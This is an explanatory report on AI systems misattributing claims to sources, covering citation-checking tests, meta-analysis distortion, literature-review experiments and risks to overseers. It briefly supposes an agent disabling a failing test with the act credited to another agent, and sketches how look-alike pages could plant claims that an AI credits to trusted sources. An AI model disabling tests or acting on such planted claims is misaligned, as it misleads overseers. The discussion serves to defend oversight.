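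A stricter prompt told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic was right. It raised detection of same-document swaps to 84.4–97.9%, but every model also flagged more of the valid citations, by 1 to 25 percentage points. Because the prompt made the models more likely to flag citations in general, it would work better as a first pass reviewed by a person than as an automatic filter.

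Models have a harder job when they must find the sources themselves. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, agents searched legal databases to check excerpts that mostly came from briefs. An agent using GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught 62.8% with Opus 4.8, and 76.1% of its flags were right. The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. None of these categories covers only citations to the wrong source.

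In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers whole scientific papers without saying which claims to check. They planted 45 citation errors in 15 astrophysics papers and another 45 in 15 machine-learning papers, alongside errors in mathematics, numbers and general consistency. Each citation error changed what a sentence said about the cited work but not the citation itself. For example, one edit changed "observed" to "predicted by hydrodynamic simulations", although the cited paper is purely observational. Some edits credit one paper with another's method, but many produce claims that probably no source supports, so the results cover more than cross-source misattribution.

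The best detection rates were far below those in the legal tests. In astrophysics, the team's own system, Skepthical, caught 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system in the main comparison caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical always reads the cited paper for the claims it selects. Claude Code had the same instructions and could also download papers, but it never did.

In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53.3% of the errors and Claude Code 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. More of the errors were recognisable from general knowledge of the field (14 of 45, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics), and the models' knowledge of the literature seemed better. Making a system read the cited papers therefore matters most in fields where the model's knowledge is weak.

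Choosing what to check was a problem too. Skepthical's citation module first selects one claim for every 10,000 characters of a paper, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious. In astrophysics, the module identified only 11 of the 21 citation errors that the full review caught, mainly because it hadn't selected the other claims. Systems also find obvious errors more easily than subtle ones. On average, ten systems detected 24.3% of blatant citation errors in astrophysics, such as a reversed conclusion, and 8.7% of subtle ones, such as a slightly altered number.

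### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

All three papers warn that planted errors may not represent the ones models make themselves. Qian and colleagues tested this directly by comparing 928 planted examples, about a third of which were correct citations, with errors made by Gemini, Claude and GPT models. Software first identified 2,468 apparent errors, in which a model gave the right answer but cited a page outside the known evidence. These initially looked harder to detect than planted errors, with scores of 70–90% compared with 92–97%.

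Much of that gap came from faulty labels. Two annotators reviewed every case where a checking system had disagreed with the software and found that 450 of the supposed errors were correct citations. The team's system caught 97.3–98.6% of the remaining 1,909 errors and wrongly flagged 5.4–12.3% of the 450 correct citations. Every error it missed had partial support on the cited page. So real errors aren't always harder to catch than planted ones, and a test that relies on automatic labels can underrate a good checker.

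These were wrong pages in the right document, though, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for wrong sources. Systems probably confuse sources that resemble each other, so tests that substitute an unrelated source are likely too easy. In a small extra test, *Is this Citation on Point?* replaced the cited case with one that the cited case discusses, either to criticise it or to explain why it doesn't apply. Models caught 68% to 100% of these swaps, but there were only about 35 examples of each kind, too few to rank the models.

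To test how well a checker works on a particular kind of report, someone can plant errors in a few such reports by swapping the citations of two sources on the same question. A person should confirm that each swap creates an error, because the new source may also support the claim. Qian and colleagues discarded 32 of their 1,000 constructed examples for that reason.

### Searching for a better source

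Step 4 covers only the sources that come with the report. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches the wider literature. It receives a passage with the citation removed and looks for the paper that fits best. It can search titles, abstracts and full text, and request the sentences around the passage. A checker can then compare the agent's choice with the original citation. Later runs exclude the papers the agent has already chosen, so it can also suggest alternatives.

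Part of the motivation was that an LLM judge can be far too strict. When the team showed GPT-4o correct citations from published papers, it accepted only 16–17% of them when given the abstract and 36–38% when given the full text. GPT-4o is an old model, and current judges may do much better, but an abstract will often omit the detail that a citation relies on. Adding the ability to search inside papers to an earlier agent, with Kimi-K2 as the model, raised its accuracy from 36.2% to 57.7%, and letting it ask for context as well raised it to 59.7%.

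The best version of CiteGuard, which used DeepSeek-R1, found the paper the original writer had cited for 68.1% of 130 passages from computer science papers, compared with 69.2% for people. It cost about half a cent per citation. A mismatch between CiteGuard's choice and the writer's citation is weak evidence of an error, because people searching for the right paper also chose a different one, or none, almost a third of the time. Many of CiteGuard's other choices were reasonable. When alternatives approved by annotators also counted as correct, Choi and colleagues measured 71.6% agreement with CiteGuard's first suggestion and 82.6% with its first five.

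CiteGuard did much worse in biomedicine than in computer science. On 20 biomedical passages, the version with Kimi-K2 found the original citation only 28.3% of the time, barely more than the earlier agent (26.6%). On 20 passages from physics and mathematics, it found the citation 55.0% of the time, close to its score in computer science. Its results also depend on what its database, Semantic Scholar, contains.

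For an AI-written report, CiteGuard is most useful after step 4 has failed to find a source in the set that supports a claim. A wider search may find a paper that does, and an editor can then cite it instead of deleting the claim. But if the system never fetched that paper, the claim didn't come from it during the research, so the editor should read the paper before relying on it.

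## Literature reviews

A literature review combines the findings of many studies on one question. A systematic review looks for every relevant study using a stated method. Many systematic reviews also include a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of the studies' results and usually gives larger studies more weight. If an AI system credits a finding to the wrong study, the finding gets the wrong weight.

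### How a swap changes the result

Weighted by participants, the mean effect of trial A (1,000 participants, 0.10) and trial B (100 participants, 0.60) is

(1,000 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.60) / 1,100 = 0.145

If an AI summary swaps the two findings, the same calculation gives

(1,000 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.10) / 1,100 = 0.555

The treatment now looks almost four times as effective.

Swapping the two trials' effects shifts the average by the difference in participants times the difference in effect, divided by the total number of participants (900 × 0.50 / 1,100 = 0.41). If the trials were the same size, the average would not change. If the review also included eight other trials with 1,000 participants each, the shift would fall to about 0.05. A swap therefore distorts the average most in a small review whose studies differ greatly in size.

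If the summary swaps the trials' sizes along with their effects, the average is still correct at 0.145, but everything else the reviewers know about the trials is attached to the wrong results. Reviewers usually rate each study's risk of bias and may repeat the analysis without the weakest studies. Suppose trial B is the weak one because its patients knew which treatment they were getting. Leaving it out should reduce the estimate to trial A's 0.10. After a swap, leaving out "trial B" removes the 0.10 and leaves an estimate of 0.60.

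Swapping two trials' results can also reverse a comparison between groups. If trial A treated adults, trial B treated children, and the treatment worked much better in children, a summary that swaps the results will show it working much better in adults, even if the trials are the same size.

People make similar mistakes. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* describes a meta-analysis in which one trial's hospital admissions for heart failure were swapped between the treatment and control groups. The error changed the pooled risk ratio from 0.78 to 0.73, so the apparent reduction in risk was 27% instead of 22%. It also lowered I², a measure of how much the trials disagree beyond chance, from 46% to 0%. The swap was within one trial rather than between sources, but it shows that misplaced numbers can make a set of studies look more consistent than it is.

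Most extraction errors probably do less harm than the two-trial example suggests. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* summarises a study in which Jones and colleagues checked 42 systematic reviews and found errors in half of them. All the data-handling errors changed the summary results, but none changed a review's conclusions. In another study the paper summarises, errors shifted pooled risk ratios by only 0.01 to 0.05. Both studies counted every kind of extraction error, such as confusing a standard deviation with a standard error, and did not report how many involved the wrong study.

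### How a later review copies the error

A reviewer who takes trial A's effect from an earlier review, without opening trial A's report, will copy any swapped results in that review. Anyone who checks the new claim against its citation will find support for it, because the earlier review does list 0.60 as trial A's effect.

Baethge and Jergas (2025) estimated in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* that 5.3% of citations in medical texts are to a document that only repeats someone else's finding. Each such citation can carry an earlier error into a new text.

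The error can also be in the original paper. One of the agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues audited listed 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method, but that score belonged to the baseline the method was meant to beat. A reviewer could quote the score accurately from that paper and still attribute it to the wrong method.

Journals can't be relied on to remove wrong-source citations before publication, since they often miss fabricated references, which are much easier to detect. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 2,241 biology preprints containing references that matched no known work with their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

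### A test on 102 articles

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested how well AI tools handle a whole literature. They used a human-written review of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. According to the review's classification, 18 of the articles discussed the plume in substance and 84 mentioned it in passing.

Three tools received PDFs of all 102 articles: Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5) and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, with Gemini 3.5). They had no access to the web or the human review. Each first filled in a table with one row per article and 17 columns, which covered details such as how the article used the term, what it said about the origin of the air and which hazards it described. Each row had to include a supporting quotation and its page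 number.

A script then searched the PDF listed in each row for that row's quotations. It ignored differences in hyphenation and spacing, so only changes in wording counted as failures.

| Result | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Word for word in the named article | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Also on the named page | 100 | 98 | 42 |

In its seven failed quotations, NotebookLM dropped or changed words without marking the change, but the text still came from the right article. So none of the 302 quotations came from the wrong source. In a random sample, that would mean the true rate of wrong-source quotations was probably below about 1%, but this sample wasn't quite random, because the three tools quoted largely the same articles and each tool ran only once. The result also applies only to the quotation column. The researchers could check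 just four of the other columns, so a value that had moved from one article's row to another's could easily have gone unnoticed.

The tools then each wrote a synthesis of the same 102 articles on ten set themes, with a source and page for every claim. Two experts on severe storms scored the texts without knowing which tool had written which. One of them, the lead author of the human review, also checked direct quotations against the PDFs. The check covered every quotation in the Codex and NotebookLM texts, but only those in the first two themes of Claude's text.

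Codex used no direct quotations, and the Claude quotations that the expert checked were all accurate. NotebookLM used two and cited both incorrectly. It credited one to an article by Fery and Faranda, but the sentence comes from a referee's comment on their manuscript, and the page number it gave doesn't exist in the article. It credited the other to the right article but gave the wrong page number. Only the first error is a cross-source misattribution, and two quotations are too few to estimate an error rate.

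The quotation check didn't cover paraphrases, which made up most of the claims in the syntheses. The experts' average ratings for accuracy ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5, depending on the tool and the expert. Those ratings cover every kind of factual error, so they don't show how often a paraphrase cited the wrong article.

Both experts objected to how the tools described agreement in the literature. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. Claiming that all the articles agree can also be misattribution, because it credits every article with the same view, including any that don't contain it.

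### A table before the prose

The quotation results support having the tool build a table for a review, then checking the table with a script before writing any prose. Al Kalbani and colleagues point out that the script could check every quotation in the tables, whereas the expert had to find the quotations in the syntheses by hand.

Their tables had only one supporting quotation per article. For a review, it's safer to require a quotation and page for every value that will appear in the text. A table for the running example might look like this:

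| Paper | Participants | Effect | Quotation for the effect | Page | Whose result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 1,000 | 0.10 | "the mean effect was 0.10" | 6 | Its own |
| Trial B | 100 | 0.60 | "the mean effect was 0.60" | 4 | Its own |
| Earlier review | | 0.60 | "trial B found an effect of 0.60" | 11 | Trial B's |

A script can test whether each quotation appears on the named page of the named paper, and whether the quotation contains the number in the effect column. If a model puts 0.60 in trial A's row, there are three possibilities:

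- The quotation isn't in trial A's report, and the search fails.
- The quotation is genuine and says 0.10, and the numbers don't match.
- The quotation comes from a passage where trial A's report discusses trial B, and the row passes both tests.

The last column is for the third case, and a person has to fill it in or confirm it. It also keeps the reviewers from counting the earlier review as a second source of evidence for trial B's result.

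Ordinary software should then calculate totals and averages from the table. *PARIS* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for systematic reviews, calls the numbers its agents write the least reliable part of its output. In one run, different agents counted either 13 or 19 studies that predate large language models, because they defined the category differently.

Once the rows have passed, a person or a model can write the text from them. The writer can still mix up two rows, so someone needs to compare the numbers in the finished text with the table, which is much quicker than going back to 102 PDFs.

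The method can credit the right paper only if that paper is in the set. Al Kalbani and colleagues also asked five AI tools to search for the 102 articles, and the best found 42. With a university library login, Codex went from 42 to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. A tool that can't open an original article may have to rely on a later one that repeats its finding, though the researchers didn't measure how often this happens. It makes sense to collect the originals, through a library if necessary, before building the table.

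### Accurate quotations, poor judgment

A table of accurate quotations can still misrepresent the literature. All three tools correctly identified the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in substance, but they also put many of the passing mentions in that group. Codex, which had the best record on quotations and page numbers, did this with 79% of the 84 passing mentions, NotebookLM with 77% and Claude Code with 40%. Codex and NotebookLM agreed with the human classification only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.09), and Claude Code did somewhat better (0.34).

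An article that mentions a topic in passing often repeats other people's findings. If a review treats the article as a study of that topic, it may credit the article with one of those findings, and checking the quotation against the article won't reveal the error.

In another column, NotebookLM reported a prefrontal trough, a line of low pressure ahead of a cold front, in 33 articles that don't describe one according to the human review. It also identified six of the seven articles that do. The study didn't investigate why the false reports occurred. The tool may have carried the idea over from other articles in the set, or it may have read too much into each one. Either way, a separate quotation for this column would have made many of the errors easy to spot.

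Other evidence suggests that extraction gets harder when a column requires interpretation. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight specific questions about journal articles with 86–98% accuracy. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, reports an evaluation in which leading models reached only about 0.67 on F1, a score that accounts for both missed and wrong entries. The evaluators concluded that the models weren't reliable enough to use unsupervised. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, and the studies used different papers and questions, so the gap between the figures doesn't show how much interpretation lowers performance.

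The experiment with the weather articles was limited to one topic and one prompt per task. The synthesis prompt set heavy penalties for unsupported statements and included no request for interpretation, which may explain why one expert found all three texts uninsightful. The experts gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, so their ratings don't show which tool writes the best reviews.

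### How often people get citations wrong

Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies in which researchers checked a total of about 32,000 citations in medical texts against the cited sources. They use "quotation" to mean any claim with a reference, whether or not it uses the source's exact words.

| Type of error | Estimated share of citations | 95% confidence interval |
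|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% |
| Major: the source doesn't support the claim or says something seriously different | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% |
| Minor: a smaller factual slip | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% |
| Second-hand: the source only repeats the finding | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% |

(The rows come from overlapping sets of studies, so they don't add up to the total.)

In one major error, a text claimed that short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that didn't mention the condition. In a minor one, an author wrote of "42 patients" where the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Results varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They found no sign of improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s.

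Some of the errors counted in these rows are probably wrong-source errors, but no row gives their rate. Baethge and Jergas mention that authors may revise a manuscript without updating its references, which can leave a true claim attributed to the wrong paper.

Older error estimates look higher mainly because of how researchers calculated them. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4%. Some of the studies they used had divided the number of errors by the number of references, but authors often cite the same reference more than once. Jergas and Baethge later estimated the number of citations for those studies, which lowered the rate across the same 28 studies to 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, found a similar gap, with 14.5% of cited claims inaccurate but 24.1 errors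 per 100 references.

Comparisons between people and AI systems need the same care. The closest match is *OpenBioRQ*, in which two LLM judges rejected 10.6% and 15.9% of AI models' biomedical citations. Both studies count claim–citation pairs in medicine or biology, and their results are similar. But people checked the human texts while models checked the AI ones, the texts had different purposes, and *OpenBioRQ* left out references to works that don't exist. The figures don't suggest that AI models cite much better than medical authors do, and they can't show which is worse.

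Human errors in data extraction need a separate comparison because they concern numbers that reviewers copy into a table. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* cites an investigation of 201 systematic reviews of adverse events, which found errors in 17% of extractions (1,762 of 10,386). *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* describes what appears to be the same investigation and reports that 85.1% of the reviews contained at least one error. The second figure is five times the first only because it is a percentage of reviews rather than of extractions. A fair test of the table method would use the same papers, compare the method's error rate per value with the 17%, and count values taken from the wrong paper separately.

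### OpenScholar and other scholarly systems

OpenScholar, an AI system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, specialises in research questions. It searches 45 million scientific papers and writes answers with citations. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), a press release about a paper in *Nature*, reports that the system cited sources as accurately as human experts.

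The release doesn't give an error rate for either the system or the experts, so matching them doesn't mean that the citations were nearly all correct. The 16.9% for medical texts isn't a substitute, because OpenScholar's experts were answering set questions in several sciences. The release also reports that 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by experts 51% of the time, or 70% when the system used the larger model GPT-4o. Neither figure measures citation accuracy, because a reader may prefer an answer that is more complete or better written.

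In *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, OpenScholar's small model scored 58.0 out of 100 on long answers to computer science questions. The commercial tools Elicit and SciSpace scored 85.5 and 84.6, and OpenAI Deep Research scored 79.4. OpenScholar cost less than half a cent per question.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) explains that each of these scores is an average of four measures, only two of which, citation precision and citation recall, concern citations. The scores therefore don't measure citation accuracy either. An LLM judge scores both citation measures, and as in ALCE, neither separates wrong-source citations from unsupported claims.

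Precision in this test also differs from the version described earlier in that it counts partial support. "A trial with 1,000 participants found an effect of 0.60 [2]" could therefore count in a system's favour, since trial B's report contains the 0.60. Recall requires full support, so the same sentence should fail on recall if the judge notices that trial B had only 100 participants.

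## Oversight and decisions that rest on AI summaries

Officials, regulators and safety teams often have to act on material they don't have time to read. If they rely on an AI summary, they need to know the source of each claim to decide whom to question and how much weight to give the claim. They also need to know the sources to judge whether two reports that agree are independent or one is repeating the other. A summary can state every finding correctly and still mislead them on all of this by crediting the findings to the wrong sources.

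### Three cases

Suppose an official is deciding whether to fund the treatment from the two-trial example, and an AI-written brief credits trial B's effect of 0.60 to trial A. The official will give trial B's result, which came from 100 patients, the weight of trial A's 1,000, and will send any questions to the wrong researchers. If the brief also credits the result to a review that only repeats it, the official will see what look like two separate findings.

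Faulty references have appeared in reports that organisations commission or publish to inform decisions. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, reports that Deloitte acknowledged errors in two reports and amended them, and that EY Canada recalled another in May 2026. The magazine doesn't report how many of the errors involved the wrong source or link any of them to a bad decision, so the claim that crediting claims to the wrong source leads to bad decisions is an extrapolation.

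An AI system could make the same kind of mistake when summarizing AI safety reports. If model X complied with 2% of harmful requests in a test and model Y with 30%, a summary that swapped the results might lead a regulator to question X's developer about a failure that never happened and to approve Y. The system could also credit a developer's own test to an outside evaluator, which would make the test look like independent confirmation.

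This case is an extrapolation too, but something similar has happened on a small scale. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for their own work. One noticed that a summary of a paper named GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, which can read images. She let it pass because it "kind of doesn't matter". The same error could matter a lot in a safety review, where the two versions might have different test results. The error was in a summary of one paper, so it doesn't show how often models confuse two reports.

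The third case is a summary of what several AI agents did. Suppose agent B switches off a failing test, and the summary attributes this to agent A. The overseer stops A, and B carries on. Or B checks its own work and the summary credits the check to A, so the overseer believes a second agent reviewed it. This is also an extrapolation, and the closest evidence is Bogdan and Lindsey's experiment, in which several large open models mixed up who did what when one sentence described two people's actions. A log normally records which agent took each action, so software can copy the agent's name and a link to the log entry into the summary instead of leaving this to the model.

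### How often readers check

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified AI answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

Usage logs suggest that readers rarely open the sources. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed the use of Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Readers followed a link to at least one cited paper in 5.5% of the reports that an LLM judge rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. These figures understate how much people check, because clicking a citation in Asta first opens a card with supporting excerpts, which may be all a reader needs. The click rate on these citations rose by 27% between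 a user's first and fourth queries, so some people seem to learn to use them.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links made participants trust the answers more, even when the links were broken, invalid or made up.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing wrong-source citations. Its 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and saw answers with no citations, relevant ones, or random ones taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust overall, though random ones raised it less than relevant ones. The study counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as checking it, and participants did this on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer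 about as much as one with no citations (7.55 and 7.73 out of 10). That comparison isn't conclusive, because people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

Onweller and colleagues found that the links in AI-written reports usually lead to a page on the right topic, so they are much harder to recognise as wrong than a random web address.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people, showing sources or the chatbot's confidence had only a small effect on how people rated an answer, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Overseers often don't learn this until much later, if at all, so they may act on their first impression.

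Knowing the subject helps readers notice wrong attributions. Two of the researchers in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study decided to check claims because they suspected, from what they already knew, that the tool had attributed them wrongly. Overseers are at a disadvantage because they use summaries when they haven't read the material. Another researcher in the study checked one quotation, found it basically right, and didn't check the next two.

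A citation does not show that the AI system opened the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that two systems using OpenAI's search tool opened between 9% and 30% of the links they cited, depending on the system and the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened at most 3.5%. They cited mostly from search results, which can contain enough text to support a claim but may leave out the context.

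### How a wrong label changes which claim wins

Sources often disagree, and a model may settle the disagreement before a person sees the summary. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the name of the source affects which side a model takes. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, organisations and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. The model had to choose version A or B, first with no sources named and then with a source on each table. The effect of the sources is

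source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

For example, if a model chooses A 50% of the time when no sources are given and 60% of the time when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues also reversed the order of the tables so that a habit of choosing the first table wouldn't distort the result.

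Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. All of them also favoured claims with a source over claims without one.

The subjects were fictional and both versions were plausible, so the label alone caused the shift. If an AI system credits a forum post to a ministry and the ministry's notice to the forum, a model that later compares them will therefore tend to favour the forum's claim. The error would change which claim the summary presents as true, as well as the source it credits.

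Repetition can outweigh the source. Schuster and colleagues put one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, from the same user | 30 points |
| Twice, from two different users | 34 points |
| Once, with two users named as its source | 6 points |

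When the table appeared twice, every model favoured the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. When it appeared once with two names on it, the models still favoured the government. They responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources that agreed. An overseer should therefore be wary of claims in a summary that "most sources" support something.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a similar instruction reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model. The experiment used short tables and forced choices, with no step-by-step reasoning, so current commercial systems may behave differently when they write a long report.

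These results suggest that someone could exploit misattribution by publishing a false claim on a page that closely resembles a trusted source's page, hoping that an AI system will confuse the two. If the system credits the claim to the trusted source, a model that reads the system's notes would probably give the claim more weight, and a filter that removes untrusted sources by name would let it through. Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of a source's name, but they didn't test whether a planted claim gains weight after a system credits it to a trusted source.

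In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models criticised a claim with flawed statistics every time they saw it alone and were told to review the statistics. They mostly failed to criticise the same claim when it appeared among four sources. Adding impossible statistics to the weakest source's claim made that source dominant almost as effectively as adding valid ones. This problem is related to misattribution but differs from it, because the claim gained weight by looking rigorous and not by carrying another source's name.

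### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the accounting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents, with 45 citations. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* concluded that only five of them were accurate. GPTZero matched another 28 to real sources despite wrong titles, authors or dates, and couldn't confidently identify the other 12. It also judged whether the sources it had identified supported KPMG's claims. Combining its two lists gives:

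| Reference | Number | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, altered details | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Not identifiable | 12 | Not judged | Not judged | Not judged |

GPTZero calls 16 of the references hallucinations, but it found a likely real source for each. The report therefore contained at most 12 fabricated references, and possibly none.

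The clearer problem was that 14 real sources didn't support the claims they were cited for. Seven more sources gave only partial support. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim.

Most of the 14 look like unsupported claims. KPMG's report said that the Japanese railway company JR East uses AI agents to predict disruptions, for example, and apparently cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. Two cases are closer to confusion between sources:

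- A case study about the Austrian energy company Verbund seems to describe technology from Qurrent, a start-up it invests in, and adds details that the cited press release doesn't contain. Both companies appear in that press release, so this is a mix-up between companies rather than documents.
- One footnote appears two paragraphs too late, which attaches a real source to the wrong claim.

GPTZero doesn't report looking for the failed claims in the other cited sources, so the number of wrong-source citations is unknown. Its statement that around half of the claims were "fake or misattributed" combines different errors, as does the AI-generated summary in OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

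GPTZero sells a tool for checking citations and advertises it in the same article, so it benefits from making the problem look serious. Independent evidence supports the finding that KPMG's report contained false claims. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, the *Financial Times* verified inaccuracies in the report, and the bank UBS and Swiss Federal Railways said its descriptions of their AI use were wrong. KPMG withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published. This evidence does not confirm GPTZero's count of hallucinated references, which depends on its own definition, or its conclusion that an AI research tool caused the errors.

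GPTZero found that trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already covered the report by then, and that ChatGPT and Gemini cited it. In The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls the resulting errors "secondary hallucinations". An overseer who found the same claim in KPMG's report, a trade magazine and a chatbot's answer could easily count three sources when there was only one.

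### When a flawed summary is still worth using

People misattribute claims too, and roughly one in six citations in medical texts contains some kind of error. Without an AI summary, people also might not read the material at all.

Suppose a safety team has 200 agent logs, one of which records a serious incident, and time to read only ten. Reading ten at random gives a 5% chance of finding it. Now suppose an AI summary of all 200 mentions the incident 80% of the time, but names the wrong agent in one in ten of those cases. The team would then have the right agent 72% of the time. Even with those errors, the summary is far better than leaving the logs unread, provided that it links to the right log and the team opens that log to check the agent's name before acting.

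A summary that credits claims to the wrong source can be good enough for broad questions. If a summary of 50 incident reports swaps the names of two companies, a regulator can still use it to count how many reports describe a data leak, but not to decide which company to investigate.

Trusting citations without checking them can be reasonable when a source has a good record. In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), the computer scientist Nelson Liu says he almost never checks the sources Wikipedia cites. AI research tools don't yet have such a record, since audits still find many citations that don't support the claims they're attached to.

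Relying on an unchecked summary is hardest to justify when a decision depends on one or two attributions, when agreement between sources is the main evidence, or when someone would benefit from a misattribution. Before restricting a model or stopping an agent, an overseer should open the original test report or log and confirm that it names that model or agent.
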